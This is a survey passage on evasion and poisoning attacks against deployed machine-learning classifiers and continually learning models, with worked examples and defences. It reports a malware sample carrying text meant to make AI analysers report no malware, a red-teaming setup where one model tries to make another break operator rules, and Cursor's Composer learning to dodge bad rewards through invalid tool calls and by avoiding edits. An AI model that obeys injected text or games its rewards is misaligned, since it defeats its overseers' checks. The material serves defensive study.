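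Researchers carried out the Cylance, Proofpoint and Kaspersky attacks. MITRE also lists a malware prototype that Check Point Research found in 2025, and that one seems to have come from outside the research community. It contained text telling any AI system that examined it to report no malware, but this did not work on the models Check Point tried.

### Phishing

A phishing page imitates a company's website, so it has to keep its appearance and the form that collects passwords has to work. *Raze to the ground* (2023) describes an attack that rewrites a page's HTML without affecting either. The attack tries different rewrites and uses the detector's responses as feedback. It needed only 30 queries to defeat the best research detectors of the time.

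A phishing page must also fool the person who visits it, which may not be hard. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reports a user study in which people who said they often visited a brand's website were worse at spotting phishing pages, probably because they were overconfident.

The clearest criminal use of adversarial examples in MITRE's catalogue comes from the 2022 logs of a commercial phishing detector. The operators of some phishing sites altered company logos by hand, using several simple methods. The altered logos fooled the model that looks for imitated brands, so the attacks would have succeeded in a test of that model alone, but other parts of the detector still flagged the sites.

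### Image moderation

Someone posting banned images online has more freedom than a malware author, because an edited image only has to remain recognisable, while edited malware still has to run. In *Old Tricks, New Models*, Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary edits could get such images past three commercial moderation services. They used seven edits that require no knowledge of the target: two kinds of blur, two kinds of random noise and three fixed changes of colour. They first sent each service 1,000 unedited pornographic images, and the services flagged between 91% and 98.5% of them. They then applied each edit to the flagged images and counted how many each service accepted.

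The most effective colour change had a success rate of 6% on one service and 44% on another. The other two colour changes stayed below 5% on all three services. Blur and noise can be weak or strong, so the researchers limited them with a similarity score, where 1 means identical to the original. With a minimum score of 0.6, one kind of noise got 30% to 46% of images through, depending on the service. The researchers counted only one version of each image, the strongest that the limit allowed. A user who could upload several versions would do at least as well.

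Success also depended on what the images showed. On one service, the best colour change worked on 8% of the pornographic images but 35% of a mixed set of sexual, violent and self-harm images. Self-harm images got past the classifier most easily in the mixed set. Testing a service only on pornography would therefore overstate its safety.

Without the similarity limit, strong enough noise got nearly every image past that service, but some pictures may have been too damaged to be useful. The researchers measured similarity with a formula and did not ask viewers what they could still recognise. They also tested the services alone, whereas a large platform may add human reviewers and user reports. The results matter most for small websites that rely on one service for all their moderation.

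### Do real attackers compute gradients?

The criminals in these cases used wigs, fake videos and hand-edited logos. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that this is typical, because real attackers choose the easiest method that works. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They also obtained data from a security company's phishing detector, which gave uncertain results for about 9,000 phishing pages in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data, and a sample of the rest used tricks known for decades.

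The structure of real systems also makes some laboratory attacks impractical. The first layers of Facebook's spam detection are meant to block large-scale attacks, including those that need many queries. The system also delays its response, so a spammer can't easily tell which change worked. Outsiders normally can't query the systems that watch company networks for intruders. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such a system.

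Apruzzese and colleagues add that researchers measure the effort an attack takes badly, because they count queries and ignore people's time. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. In the 2022 contest, Gao, Ampel and Samtani came third by disguising the source code of the pages, scoring 46 of a possible 80 points.

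However, the 9,000 pages were only the ones the detector was unsure about. A strong attack would make the detector confident that a page was harmless, so the sample would have missed it. Researchers also can't tell from an altered file whether its author computed a gradient or guessed. When Apruzzese and colleagues presented the paper, their answer to whether real attackers compute gradients was "We cannot prove it (yet)".

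One reply to their argument is that cheap methods are enough only while defences are weak. Suppose a hand-edited phishing page costs $10 of someone's time and half get through, so each success costs $20. A tool that computes better edits costs $5,000 to build and almost nothing per success after that, so it pays for itself after 250 successes. If the defender improves until only 2% of hand-edited pages get through, each success by hand costs $500, and a tool that still works pays for itself after ten. Blocking cheap attacks therefore gives criminals a reason to adopt expensive ones.

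Automation also reduces the effort an attack takes. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022) notes that optimised attacks on Windows malware detectors can run automatically on large numbers of files. AutoAdvExBench showed that AI agents can already write some attacks on image defences. Criminals who lack the skill to build a tool can sometimes buy one, such as ProKYC.

Nasr and colleagues present their Gmail attack as a case where attackers would already benefit from using gradients. Disguising malware by hand is slow, skilled work, and Magika's published weights made the computed attack easy. Still, they were researchers with Google's help, and nobody has reported criminals doing the same. Apruzzese and colleagues' argument therefore fits the attacks so far well. It is less reliable for predicting attacks on a classifier that already stops simple ones, though the moderation results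 suggest that many services don't yet do that.

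## What does an attacker gain when a deployed model keeps learning?

The phishers and malware authors described so far had to get each input past a model they could not change. If the model trained on the inputs it received, they could also try to move its decision boundary. How much this would help them depends on which parts of the learning process they can influence.

### The learning loop

A model that learns after release repeats a cycle. It makes a prediction on an input, someone gives feedback, a training program uses the feedback to update the weights, and the updated model handles the next inputs.

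| Stage | In a spam filter | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Input | An email arrives | Write: send any email |
| Prediction | The filter picks the inbox or the spam folder | Read: email an account of their own and look |
| Feedback | Users press "spam" or "not spam" | Write: press the buttons from their own accounts |
| Update | The training program adjusts the weights | Usually nothing directly |
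| New model | The maker puts the new weights into use | Read: send the test email again |

Some systems give outsiders more access. A firewall can learn from a website's live traffic what normal requests look like, then block everything else. *WAPP* (2026) points out that an attacker can target this training traffic, because malicious requests in it may end up on the list of permitted ones. The attacker can do this without a feedback button, by sending requests to the site. *Efficient and Robust Online Learning to Rank in Decentralized Systems* (2026) studies search systems in which users' devices train a shared ranking method and send each other model updates. Anyone who runs a device can submit updates directly and use them to push manipulated results up the rankings.

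An attacker who can influence the weights gains more from each success. Evasion gets one altered message into an inbox, while successful poisoning lets similar messages through unaltered, and into every inbox if all users share one filter. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues) notes that a system can also learn separately for each user, which would confine the damage to the accounts the attacker can reach.

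The attacker can also gain from failed attempts. A frozen spam filter gives the same email the same score every time, but a learning filter may shift its score toward the one the spammer wants even when an attempt fails. The spammer can keep trying and check progress by emailing their own account.

The effects of an attack can also last. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, a maker can delete a harmful document from a model's reference library, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from its weights. A maker who notices the problem can restore an earlier version of the model, but this also discards whatever the model has learned from honest data since then.

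### What one training step does to a target

Suppose the attacker wants the filter to misclassify one particular message, the target. Let $L^*(w)$ be the filter's loss on the target with its correct label, and let $g^*$ be the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights. The filter then trains on a message from the attacker, whose own loss has the gradient $g_p$. With a learning rate of $\eta$, the weights move from $w$ to $w - \eta g_p$. The straight-slope approximation behind FGSM, with the weights moving instead of the input, gives

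$$L^*(w - \eta g_p) - L^*(w) \approx -\eta \, g^* \cdot g_p.$$

When the dot product is positive, training on the message improves the filter's answer on the target, as usually happens with similar, honestly labelled mail. When it is zero, the target's loss barely changes, so the attacker needs it to be negative.

The simplest way to make it negative is to submit the target itself with the wrong label. Take a spam filter with no constant term and a learning rate of 0.01. The target is a spam message containing ten words from the filter's vocabulary, so its squared length $\|x\|^2$ is 10, and its score is 0.6. The filter's probability that it is spam is

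$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.6}} \approx 0.646.$$

With the logistic loss, the target's gradient is $g^* = -(1-p)x$, and the gradient for a copy marked "not spam" is $g_p = p\,x$. Their dot product is $-p(1-p)\|x\|^2$, or about −2.29. The formula therefore predicts that one copy will raise the loss on the target by 0.0229, which is close to the exact rise of 0.0234.

The score falls by $\eta p \|x\|^2$, about 0.065, to 0.535. Each further copy lowers it by slightly less than the one before, because the filter assigns the message a lower probability of being spam and so makes a smaller correction. The score is 0.292 after five copies and 0.020 after ten. The eleventh lowers it to −0.031, so the filter delivers the original message unchanged.

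The spammer did not need to know any of the weights. The scores of other messages drop too, by about 0.32 for a message that shares five of the ten words. The spammer can therefore avoid sending exact copies, but will need more messages.

In a deep network, two inputs can have similar gradients without looking alike, so poisoned data doesn't have to resemble its target. An attacker with the weights, or a good surrogate model, can search for harmless-looking data whose gradient points in the direction they want. This is called gradient matching, and *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) describes it as highly effective even when the attacker controls little of the data.

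### Honest data, filters and timing

In this example, one user can reverse the spammer's success by marking the message as spam. The score goes back up to about 0.02, and the filter blocks the message again. If both kinds of report keep coming, the filter's probability of spam settles near the share of reports that say "spam". If the spammer supplies a fifth of the reports, that probability settles at about 0.8, which is a score of 1.4, higher than the starting score. To get the message delivered reliably, the spammer must supply more than half of the reports.

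But only reports on similar mail dilute the attack. An email that shares none of the target's ten words has a dot product of zero with it, so reporting that email has no effect. The attack therefore works best on messages that honest users rarely see or report, such as those about a new product, even if the filter receives millions of other emails a day.

Large batches also weaken the attack by diluting the spammer's copies. If the filter averages the gradients of 1,000 messages before each step, eleven copies in one batch lower the target's score by only about 0.0007. At the same learning rate, the spammer would need to put eleven copies in each of about 950 batches, assuming the other messages had no effect on the target. Makers who use large batches often raise the learning rate to compensate, which removes some of this protection.

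The maker can also discard suspicious reports or limit how many each account contributes. Google security researcher Bursztein (2018) recommends such limits in the overview *Attacks against machine learning*, but notes that limiting what each account can do has also fed a black market in accounts. The main cost of poisoning a filter may then be buying enough accounts that look real.

Attackers usually don't know when the model updates. If a test email still lands in the spam folder, the filter may have rejected the poison or may not have trained on it yet. Poison computed from one version's weights may also work less well on the next. Timing matters less to the spammer with eleven copies, who can keep sending them.

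### Which systems learn after release?

In late 2026, many of the classifiers whose attackers have a financial motive keep learning after deployment. Spam filters learn from users' reports, and fraud filters learn from payments that customers later dispute. Malware detectors learn from newly collected files, some from public sharing services where anyone can submit a sample. Social media recommenders adjust to what people watch and click. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* gives these recommenders as the nearest existing example of AI systems that learn continuously. Some of these classifiers and recommenders update their weights within minutes, while others wait for the next scheduled retraining.

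The clearest public accounts of a fast loop come from Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. It learns by reinforcement learning, which makes actions that earned a high reward more likely. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25 and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, showing a suggestion earns on average

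$$0.75p - 0.25(1 - p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model should show only suggestions with at least a 25% chance of acceptance. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next training step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often.

Composer, Cursor's larger coding model, learns in a similar way. Cursor announced this in March 2026, according to Daily Dose of Data Science. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that in each cycle Cursor collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from users' sessions, turns the users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights and tests the result. If the tests find no significant regression, Cursor releases the new version, as often as every five hours. In a comparison on live users, the new version's edits were 2.28% more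 likely to stay in the code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

In the terms used here, what Cursor calls "real-time" training is retraining at intervals of a few hours, with a test before each release. The rewards are noisy, so training needs large batches, which should also dilute a small attacker's influence. Tab handles 400 million requests a day, or about 33 million every two hours, so an attacker would have to make about 330,000 requests in two hours to produce 1% of them. An attacker who wanted to change only how the model handles one obscure programming library would need far fewer.

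The testing did not prevent every fault. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer had tried to use a tool, such as a file reader, with an invalid command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a bad reward. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward did not penalise code it never wrote. Cursor caught this second fault through monitoring and changed the reward. Neither fault involved an attacker, but both show that a small flaw in how a company turns feedback into rewards can change a model's behaviour. An attacker who found such a flaw before the company did could try to exploit it.

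Other companies can build the same kind of loop. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes open-source software that takes in a coding assistant's requests, responses and accept-or-reject feedback, then sends back updated weights.

### Most frontier language models still have frozen weights

Cursor is unusual. Transformer reported in early 2026 that the weights of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, stay fixed after release. Telling a chatbot that it did well does not change its weights, and its memory of earlier chats is a separate database it can search. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026) still describes language models as trained once and then frozen, although it reports an experiment in which a model edited its own weights.

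A product can adapt without changing its weights. Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish learning within one conversation, learning through a store that lasts between conversations, and learning that changes the system's parameters, such as its weights. They describe changing weights after release as a subject of research, but the first two kinds of learning are already common in chatbots. An attacker who gets a false statement into a chatbot's memory may affect later answers, but the maker can find the entry and delete it.

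New versions also arrive faster than they used to. Basenor's *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live* (2026) reports Elon Musk's announcement that xAI's model would improve every week from use and feedback. This is a second-hand account of a promise, and weekly versions could come from ordinary retraining. Even so, a "frozen" model stays fixed only until the next release. If a company trains the next version on users' conversations, outsiders can influence it, though they may wait months to see the effect.

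*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of what faster learning could do. It put a small language model, Qwen3-8B, in conversations where another model tried to make it break its operator's rules. The system stored each conversation with a reward, trained a small set of added weights on random samples from the store, and loaded those weights into the running model. The attacking model adapted as Qwen3-8B improved. Qwen3-8B followed the rules 27.2% of the time at the start and 75.2% after training with the best method. When it was given examples from earlier conversations instead, with no change to its weights, it followed them 24.1% of the time.

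The attacker in that experiment wrote the inputs, but an automatic checker set the rewards, so each attack became a correctly labelled example of what to resist. Learning therefore helped the defender. A spammer who controls the "not spam" button has much more power. The store could also increase the effect of any false reward, because training can sample the same conversation repeatedly, over as many as 50 updates with the best method.

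### Gmail's spam filter

Bursztein reports that some of the most advanced spammer groups tried to poison Gmail's learning filter by regularly marking huge amounts of their own spam as "not spam". There were at least four large campaigns between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. The spammers used much the same method as the eleven mislabelled copies, and they did not need gradients.

Bursztein documents the attempts but gives no figures for how much spam they got through. Gmail also combined several classifiers with a system that tracks senders' reputations, so shifting one classifier might not have been enough to get spam delivered. The campaigns are strong evidence that attackers thought poisoning was worth trying, but they tell us little about how well it worked.

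According to PromptRiskDB, a site that republishes case studies from MITRE's catalogue, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual number of samples from one ransomware family on a popular malware-sharing service in 2020. Someone had used a tool to produce many variants of one file and submitted them within a short time. Some would not run, but they still counted as members of that family. A detector that trained on them might have learned the wrong signs of the ransomware. MITRE files the case as poisoning, though it isn't clear from the uploads alone what the person wanted or whether any detector got worse.

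### What did Tay learn?

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the most famous example of users corrupting a learning system, but it is a doubtful one. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016, and it was supposed to improve as it talked with people. Within a day it was posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline. Fortune (2016) wrote that Tay had picked this up from users who set out to provoke it. MITRE goes further and says that the abuse entered Tay's training data and that Tay then repeated it, unprompted, to innocent users.

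If a user told Tay to "repeat after me", it posted whatever came next. For *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016), The Verge searched Tay's more than 96,000 tweets and found that many of the nastiest were copies of this kind. Repeating a sentence on request doesn't require learning, so a chatbot with frozen weights could do it too.

Microsoft told reporters that some of Tay's replies reflected the conversations people were having with it "as it learns". But Microsoft blamed a "critical oversight for this specific attack" in its later apology and, as Fortune noted, did not explain what the oversight was. Tay gave some offensive replies without the command. Asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, it answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Tay may have picked this up from users that day, but Microsoft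 had also built it from public data before release, and a chatbot that combines phrases from such data could produce the same sentence without learning anything after release.

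## How can an attacker shift a model a little at a time?

The spammers who attacked Gmail's filter could label their own mail by pressing "not spam", but many detectors take no labels from users. An anomaly detector, for example, learns what ordinary data look like and flags whatever is too different. It often keeps learning from the inputs it accepts, to keep up with change. Extreme inputs can't poison it because it rejects them and learns nothing from them, but an attacker can send inputs that it only just accepts. Each one slightly moves the boundary of what the detector accepts, so the next can be slightly more extreme.

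### A detector that follows its own average

One of the simplest anomaly detectors turns each input into a point and keeps the average $c$ of the points it has learned from. It accepts a new point $x$ if $\|x - c\| \le r$, for a fixed radius $r$, and then updates $c$ to include $x$. Several network intrusion detection systems have used this method. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010; journal version 2012), Kloft and Laskov worked out how much effort it takes to poison such a detector.

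The attacker wants the detector to accept a point $A$ that lies outside the radius. Suppose at first that every new point comes from the attacker. The attacker's best choice is a point exactly on the boundary, in the direction of $A$, because the detector would reject a point further out and a point closer in would move the average less.

The cost depends on how much weight the detector gives to new points. If it remembers its $n$ original points and everything it has accepted since, the $k$-th new point has a weight of $1/(n+k)$, so it moves the average by $r/(n+k)$. After $i$ points the average has moved by $D$ radii, where

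$$D = \sum_{k=1}^{i} \frac{1}{n+k} \approx \ln\left(1 + \frac{i}{n}\right), \qquad \text{so} \qquad i \approx n(e^D - 1).$$

If the detector instead gives each new point a fixed weight of $1/n$, old points gradually lose their influence. Each attack point moves the average by $r/n$, so the attacker needs only $i = nD$ points. The table shows how many attack points are needed in both cases for $n = 1{,}000$.

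| Distance the average must move | Points needed if the detector remembers everything | Points needed if new points have a fixed weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 radii | about 200 | 180 |
| 1 radius | about 1,720 | 1,000 |
| 3 radii | about 19,100 | 3,000 |
| 5 radii | about 147,000 | 5,000 |

Forgetting old data therefore makes the attack much cheaper when the target is far away, but hardly cheaper when it is close.

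The exponential growth in the attacker's effort is a 2006 result by Nelson and Joseph, which Kloft and Laskov call "surprisingly optimistic". A detector that keeps all its past data also stops adapting to legitimate changes, because after a million points a new one has almost no effect. Kloft and Laskov therefore studied detectors that forget old data, and found that the effort grew only linearly. In one version, each new point replaced the most similar stored one, which should preserve the variety of the stored data. In simulations, the effort needed to attack this version still grew linearly, and with many dimensions it was easier to poison than the fixed-weight average.

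The researchers also tested that version on real web requests, using 20 known exploits as the inputs the attacker wanted accepted. The attacker had to replace between 2% and 35% of the 250 stored points. The researchers made the poisoned requests by joining pieces of ordinary ones. An attacker could put this material in the body of a request type that doesn't need one, where the server ignores it.

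### How honest traffic limits the attack

A real detector also receives honest points, which pull the average back. Let $\nu$ be the attacker's share of the new points, and suppose that the honest points are centred on the original average. With fixed weights, each new point moves the average by an expected

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\nu - (1 - \nu)D\right]$$

radii. The first term is the attacker's push, which stays the same size. The second is the honest pull, which grows as the average moves away. The two balance at

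$$D = \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}.$$

In units of distance, this is $\nu r/(1-\nu)$. An attacker who sends 5% of the points can move the average by only about $0.05r$, however long they continue. An attacker who sends 20% can move it by $0.25r$, and they would need to send 75% to move it by $3r$.

If the detector keeps every point, the average approaches this limit more slowly, but the limit stays the same because the same two forces balance there. The limit depends on the attacker's share. With $n = 1{,}000$ and a 5% share, the average gets 90% of the way to the limit after about 2,400 points with fixed weights, and after about 10,300 if the detector keeps every point.

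The web exploits needed displacements of only 0.058 to 0.179 radii, so by this formula the attacker would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. Kloft and Laskov checked the two extremes by simulation. The attack using the hardest exploit, predicted to need 15.2%, failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. The attack using the easiest, predicted to need 5.5%, failed at 4.5% and succeeded at 6%. They argue that sending so much traffic to a busy website would be very expensive. But on a site that gets a few hundred requests a day, the attacker would need to send only a few dozen a day.

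### What happens when the detector rejects honest points

The limit holds only while the detector keeps accepting honest points. If all the honest points lie within $0.9r$ of the original average, the detector accepts every one of them until the average has moved by $0.1r$, which requires an attacker's share of about 9%. If the share is larger, the detector may start to reject honest points on the side away from the attack, the ones that would have pulled the average back most.

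Each honest point the detector rejects also increases the attacker's share of the data it learns from. If the attacker sends 10% of the traffic and the detector rejects half of the honest points, the attacker supplies 10 of every 55 accepted points, or 18%. The average then moves further, which can cause more rejections. If the detector rejects all honest traffic, the limit disappears and the attacker again needs only $nD$ points.

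This runaway is noticeable because the detector blocks honest users. Kloft and Laskov propose measuring the share of honest points that the detector rejects. If it goes above a set level, the operator restores a safe version and suspends learning. With that level at 0.5%, an attacker with a 5% share can move the average by at most about $0.058r$, barely more than the $0.053r$ possible when the detector rejects no honest points. The operator needs enough data to measure the rate reliably, so Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data back, perhaps for 24 hours, before the detector learns from it, which makes online learning slower. A sudden but honest change in traffic would also cause rejections, and learning would then stop when the detector needed to adapt.

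### Boiling-frog attacks on network traffic

The best-known gradual attack is called the "boiling frog" attack, after the story that a frog will stay in a pot of water if the heat rises slowly enough. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studied it on detectors that watch large computer networks, and *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) gives a fuller account. The data came from Abilene, a US backbone network with 12 connection points and 144 traffic flows between them.

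The detector was meant to catch denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic. It used principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the directions in which data vary most. A few such directions describe most of the normal variation in a network's traffic, so the detector raised an alarm when too much of the traffic departed from them.

An attacker who plans to flood one flow can prepare by sending junk traffic, called chaff, along it while the detector is training. If the amount of chaff varies a lot, that flow becomes one of the main sources of variation in the data. PCA then includes it among the normal directions, and the later flood no longer stands out. The flows between Chicago and Los Angeles needed less preparation because their traffic already lay mostly in the normal directions, so the detector was prone to miss floods on them even before any poisoning.

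Sending all the chaff at once could set off the alarm, so in the boiling-frog version, the attacker starts with a little and multiplies the amount by a fixed factor each week, while the operator retrains the detector weekly. Nelson tested factors of 1.01, 1.02, 1.05 and 1.15, which double the chaff in about 70, 35, 14 and 5 weeks. The two larger factors made the detector miss significantly more floods within a few weeks. The smaller ones took many weeks to do the same damage but were harder to notice.

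An operator who checks new data only against the previous week's model can miss this attack, because at 5% growth each week's chaff looks much like the last. Comparing the data with a model from three months earlier would reveal a larger change, but legitimate traffic can also change a lot in that time.

The defence, also called Antidote, replaces ordinary PCA with a version that a few extreme values can't easily distort. Variance, which PCA normally uses, is very sensitive to such values. The readings 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 have a variance of 2, but changing the 12 to 30 raises it to about 68. The median distance from the median, a robust measure, is 1 in both cases. With 10% chaff, the ordinary detector became much worse at telling floods from normal traffic, while Antidote became only slightly worse. The two did about equally well on clean data.

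Gradual poisoning works better against some models than others. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) studied autoencoder-based detectors for industrial control systems. Autoencoders are neural networks that learn to compress data and then rebuild it. These detectors were more robust to poisoning, even though they trained online.

### Poisoning a face template

Some phones and door locks learn from the faces they accept. A face-recognition system typically stores embeddings of several photographs of each user as a template, and accepts a new face if its embedding is close enough to the template. Age, beards and lighting change how a face looks, so some systems add newly accepted samples to the template without asking the user to confirm them.

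*Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) showed how an attacker could use these updates to get their own face accepted. The attacker has one photograph of the victim and can stand in front of the camera, but can't see or edit the template. They compute a coloured pattern for a pair of glasses that makes the network place their face close to the victim's. When the system accepts the disguised face, it adds the sample to the template, and the boundary moves slightly towards the attacker's real face. The attacker can then wear a pattern that disguises them less. Eventually the system accepts the attacker without glasses, and it still accepts the victim.

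The researchers tested the attack on 1,000 pairs of attackers and victims, with ten photographs in each victim's original template. They counted an attack as successful when the system accepted at least half of the attacker's photographs without glasses. The table gives the results for one network, FaceNet, when the attacker knew the network.

| How the system judges a new face | Weight of stored samples | Success after 1 injection | After 3 | After 10 |
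|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the template's average | Equal | 1% | 9% | 77% |
| Distance from the template's average | Recent samples count more | 6% | 55% | 95% |
| Distance from the nearest sample | Equal | 40% | 93% | 95% |
| Distance from the nearest sample | Recent samples count more | 86% | 97% | 97% |
| A learned boundary (one-class SVM) | Equal | 6% | 35% | 81% |
| A learned boundary (one-class SVM) | Recent samples count more | 10% | 49% | 73% |

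The first two rows agree with the running-average calculation. Giving recent samples more weight, a mild form of forgetting, raised the attack's success rate after three injections from 9% to 55%. It also sped up the early stages of the attack on the other two systems, but it lowered the final success rate against the learned boundary.

Comparing a new face only with the nearest stored sample was much less safe, because the system does no averaging. If it accepts anything within $r$ of any stored sample, each injected sample extends the accepted region by up to $r$, however many honest samples the template holds. The system could accept a face $3r$ from the nearest stored sample after two well-placed injections, one at $r$ and one at $2r$ from that sample.

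The attack barely changed how often the system rejected the victim, so the victim would have had little reason to suspect anything. Lovisotto and colleagues contrast this with an earlier attack on a system that began with five samples and discarded old ones. That system rejected the victim more than 40% of the time after five injections and more than 90% after ten, because the injected samples had replaced the victim's own in the template. A victim rejected that often would probably enrol again, which would remove the injected samples. Discarding old samples can therefore make an attack faster but also easier to notice.

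The attack succeeded far less often when the attacker did not know the system's network and computed the glasses on a different one. Success after ten injections then ranged from 5% to 30%, compared with 77% to 100% when the networks matched. Most failures happened because the system never accepted the disguised face. The researchers added the glasses to photographs by computer. They chose patterns that a printer could reproduce, but real glasses in front of a real camera would give the attacker less control.

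### Detecting a steady direction

Lovisotto and colleagues also proposed a defence. Poisoned samples all have to pull the template towards the attacker's face, so they lie in nearly the same direction from the victim's average. Legitimate samples should vary more randomly. The defence measures the angle between consecutive updates and removes those that point in too similar a direction. With equal weights and the distance from the average, it caught more than 99% of attacks at the second injection, when the system still accepted the attacker's bare face less than 6% of the time.

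But an honest user's face can also change in a steady direction. A new beard, for example, shifts every photograph the same way. The researchers compared the attacks with over a million honest updates in which people had aged, grown facial hair, turned their heads or put on glasses. They set the alarm so that the share of poisoned updates it missed equaled the share of honest updates it wrongly flagged. For most kinds of change and most networks, both shares were about 6% to 7%, but for glasses they reached 14%, mainly because of sunglasses. With this alarm, a system that updates its template every day would discard an honest sample about every two weeks, and more often for someone who wears sunglasses.

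The alarm also needs two updates to compare, and 40% of attacks on the nearest-sample system had already succeeded after one. The test submitted the attacker's samples one after another, but on a real phone the victim's own updates might come in between and hide the pattern.

### Why adversarial drift looks like ordinary drift

Adversarial drift and concept drift differ in who causes the change and why, and neither fact appears in the data. A detector sees only that recent inputs differ from older ones. The running average shows how closely the two are linked. Suppose honest inputs move steadily by a distance $s$ with each new point. The average follows them at a distance $L$, and each update closes $1/n$ of the gap, so the average keeps pace when $L/n = s$, or $L = ns$. The detector goes on accepting honest inputs only if this gap is no larger than the radius, which requires

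$$s \le \frac{r}{n}.$$

An attacker who controls all the traffic moves the average by exactly $r/n$ per point. This is also the fastest honest drift that the detector can follow, so increasing $n$ slows the attacker but lowers that limit by the same factor.

Other evidence can help to distinguish an attack from natural drift. Natural drift often affects most of the traffic, while an attacker may control only a small part of it. An attack also usually pushes the detector towards accepting something harmful, so the most direct test is to check whether the inputs it has begun to accept are harmless. An anomaly detector can't do this without labels, but a person can by inspecting some of the inputs. Anti-malware companies use people in this way, with software to choose which files they examine.

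### Attacks on malware drift detectors

That software is a drift detector, which looks for files unlike those the malware classifier learned from. The classifier is more likely to be wrong about such files, so analysts inspect them, and the maker then adds them to the training data. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) attacked the classifier and the drift detector together. In most of its tests, analysts inspected the 500 files each month that had drifted most and blocked any malware they found. Those 500 files were about 8% of the month's files in the Bodmas collection and 12% in Androzoo, a collection of Android apps. A malicious file therefore had to look harmless to the classifier and stay out of the top 500.

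The attacker knew 10% of the harmless files and 10% of the malware in the training set, and used them to build surrogate models. To keep a file working, the attacker could add material to it but not remove any. In Bodmas, this meant they could change only 17 of the 2,381 features.

The researchers tried two drift detectors, CADE and Transcendent. CADE works much like the running-average detector. It uses an autoencoder to reduce each file to a short list of numbers, then measures how far the file is from the centres of the harmless and malicious groups. A file far from both counts as drifted. Transcendent uses the same lists but draws a boundary between the groups, and a file counts as typical of its group if it is well on that group's side.

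For evasion, the attacker used a single fixed change that could disguise any malicious file. Larger changes generally worked better against the classifier alone. When CADE was also in use, enlarging an already large change could lower the success rate, because the files no longer resembled anything in the training data and CADE sent them to the analysts. Transcendent was easier to fool with large changes, because it may treat a file as typical if it is deep on the harmless side of the classifier's boundary, even if it is far from every harmless file. Large changes computed on a copy of the classifier worked better against Transcendent than those computed on an autoencoder, but lost their effect faster against CADE. An attacker therefore benefits from knowing which drift detector is in use.

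The attacker poisoned the training data to plant a backdoor. They added the same change to harmless files and submitted them to services that share samples with security companies. Because the files were harmless, analysts labelled them correctly, and the classifier learned to associate the change with harmless software. The maker used a drift detector to choose new training data from the files that had drifted most, which made unusual files more likely to be included. The attacker therefore wanted the poisoned files to look unusual and the later malware to look ordinary.

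Adding more poison could lower the attacker's overall success rate against CADE, especially on Androzoo. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the autoencoder, which must rebuild each file from a short list of numbers. To distinguish many slightly different poisoned files, it had to spread them out, but there was too little room near the centre of the harmless group. It therefore learned to place files carrying the attacker's change further away, where CADE treats them as drifting. An attacker who tested only the classifier would have missed this effect and might have used too much poison.

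These results show that a drift detector can make large changes and heavy poisoning less effective, which gives attackers a reason to use smaller changes and lighter poisoning. The experiment did not test a boiling-frog attack, because the researchers retrained the models only once, on the original training data plus the attacker's files. A maker who retrains every month would also add legitimate files, which might dilute the poison, but the attacker could submit new files each month that differ only slightly from the last batch.

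## How do poisoned data damage online and continual learners?

The boiling-frog attacker increased the amount of poisoned data by a fixed factor each week, regardless of what the detector had learned. An attacker who can watch the model change can instead choose each poisoned item to suit the model's current weights. The damage to an online learner also depends on when the item arrives. If the target is a continual learner, the attacker can exploit the methods meant to preserve old knowledge.

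### Why timing matters

Training on a fixed dataset usually goes through the data many times in random order, so the position of a poisoned item hardly matters. An online learner sees each item once. Take a learner with a single weight and the rule $w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta_t(z_t - w_t)$, which moves the weight a fraction $\eta_t$ of the way towards each new number $z_t$. After 400 numbers, the influence of the $i$-th number on the final weight is

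$$\eta_i \prod_{s=i+1}^{400} (1 - \eta_s).$$

The first factor is how far the weight moved when the number arrived, and the product is the share of that movement left after later updates. If the rate stays at 0.01, the last number has about 55 times as much influence as the first, because later updates have erased most of the first one's effect. If the rate shrinks as $0.25/t$, the first number has nearly 100 times as much influence as the last, because the weight barely moves by the end.

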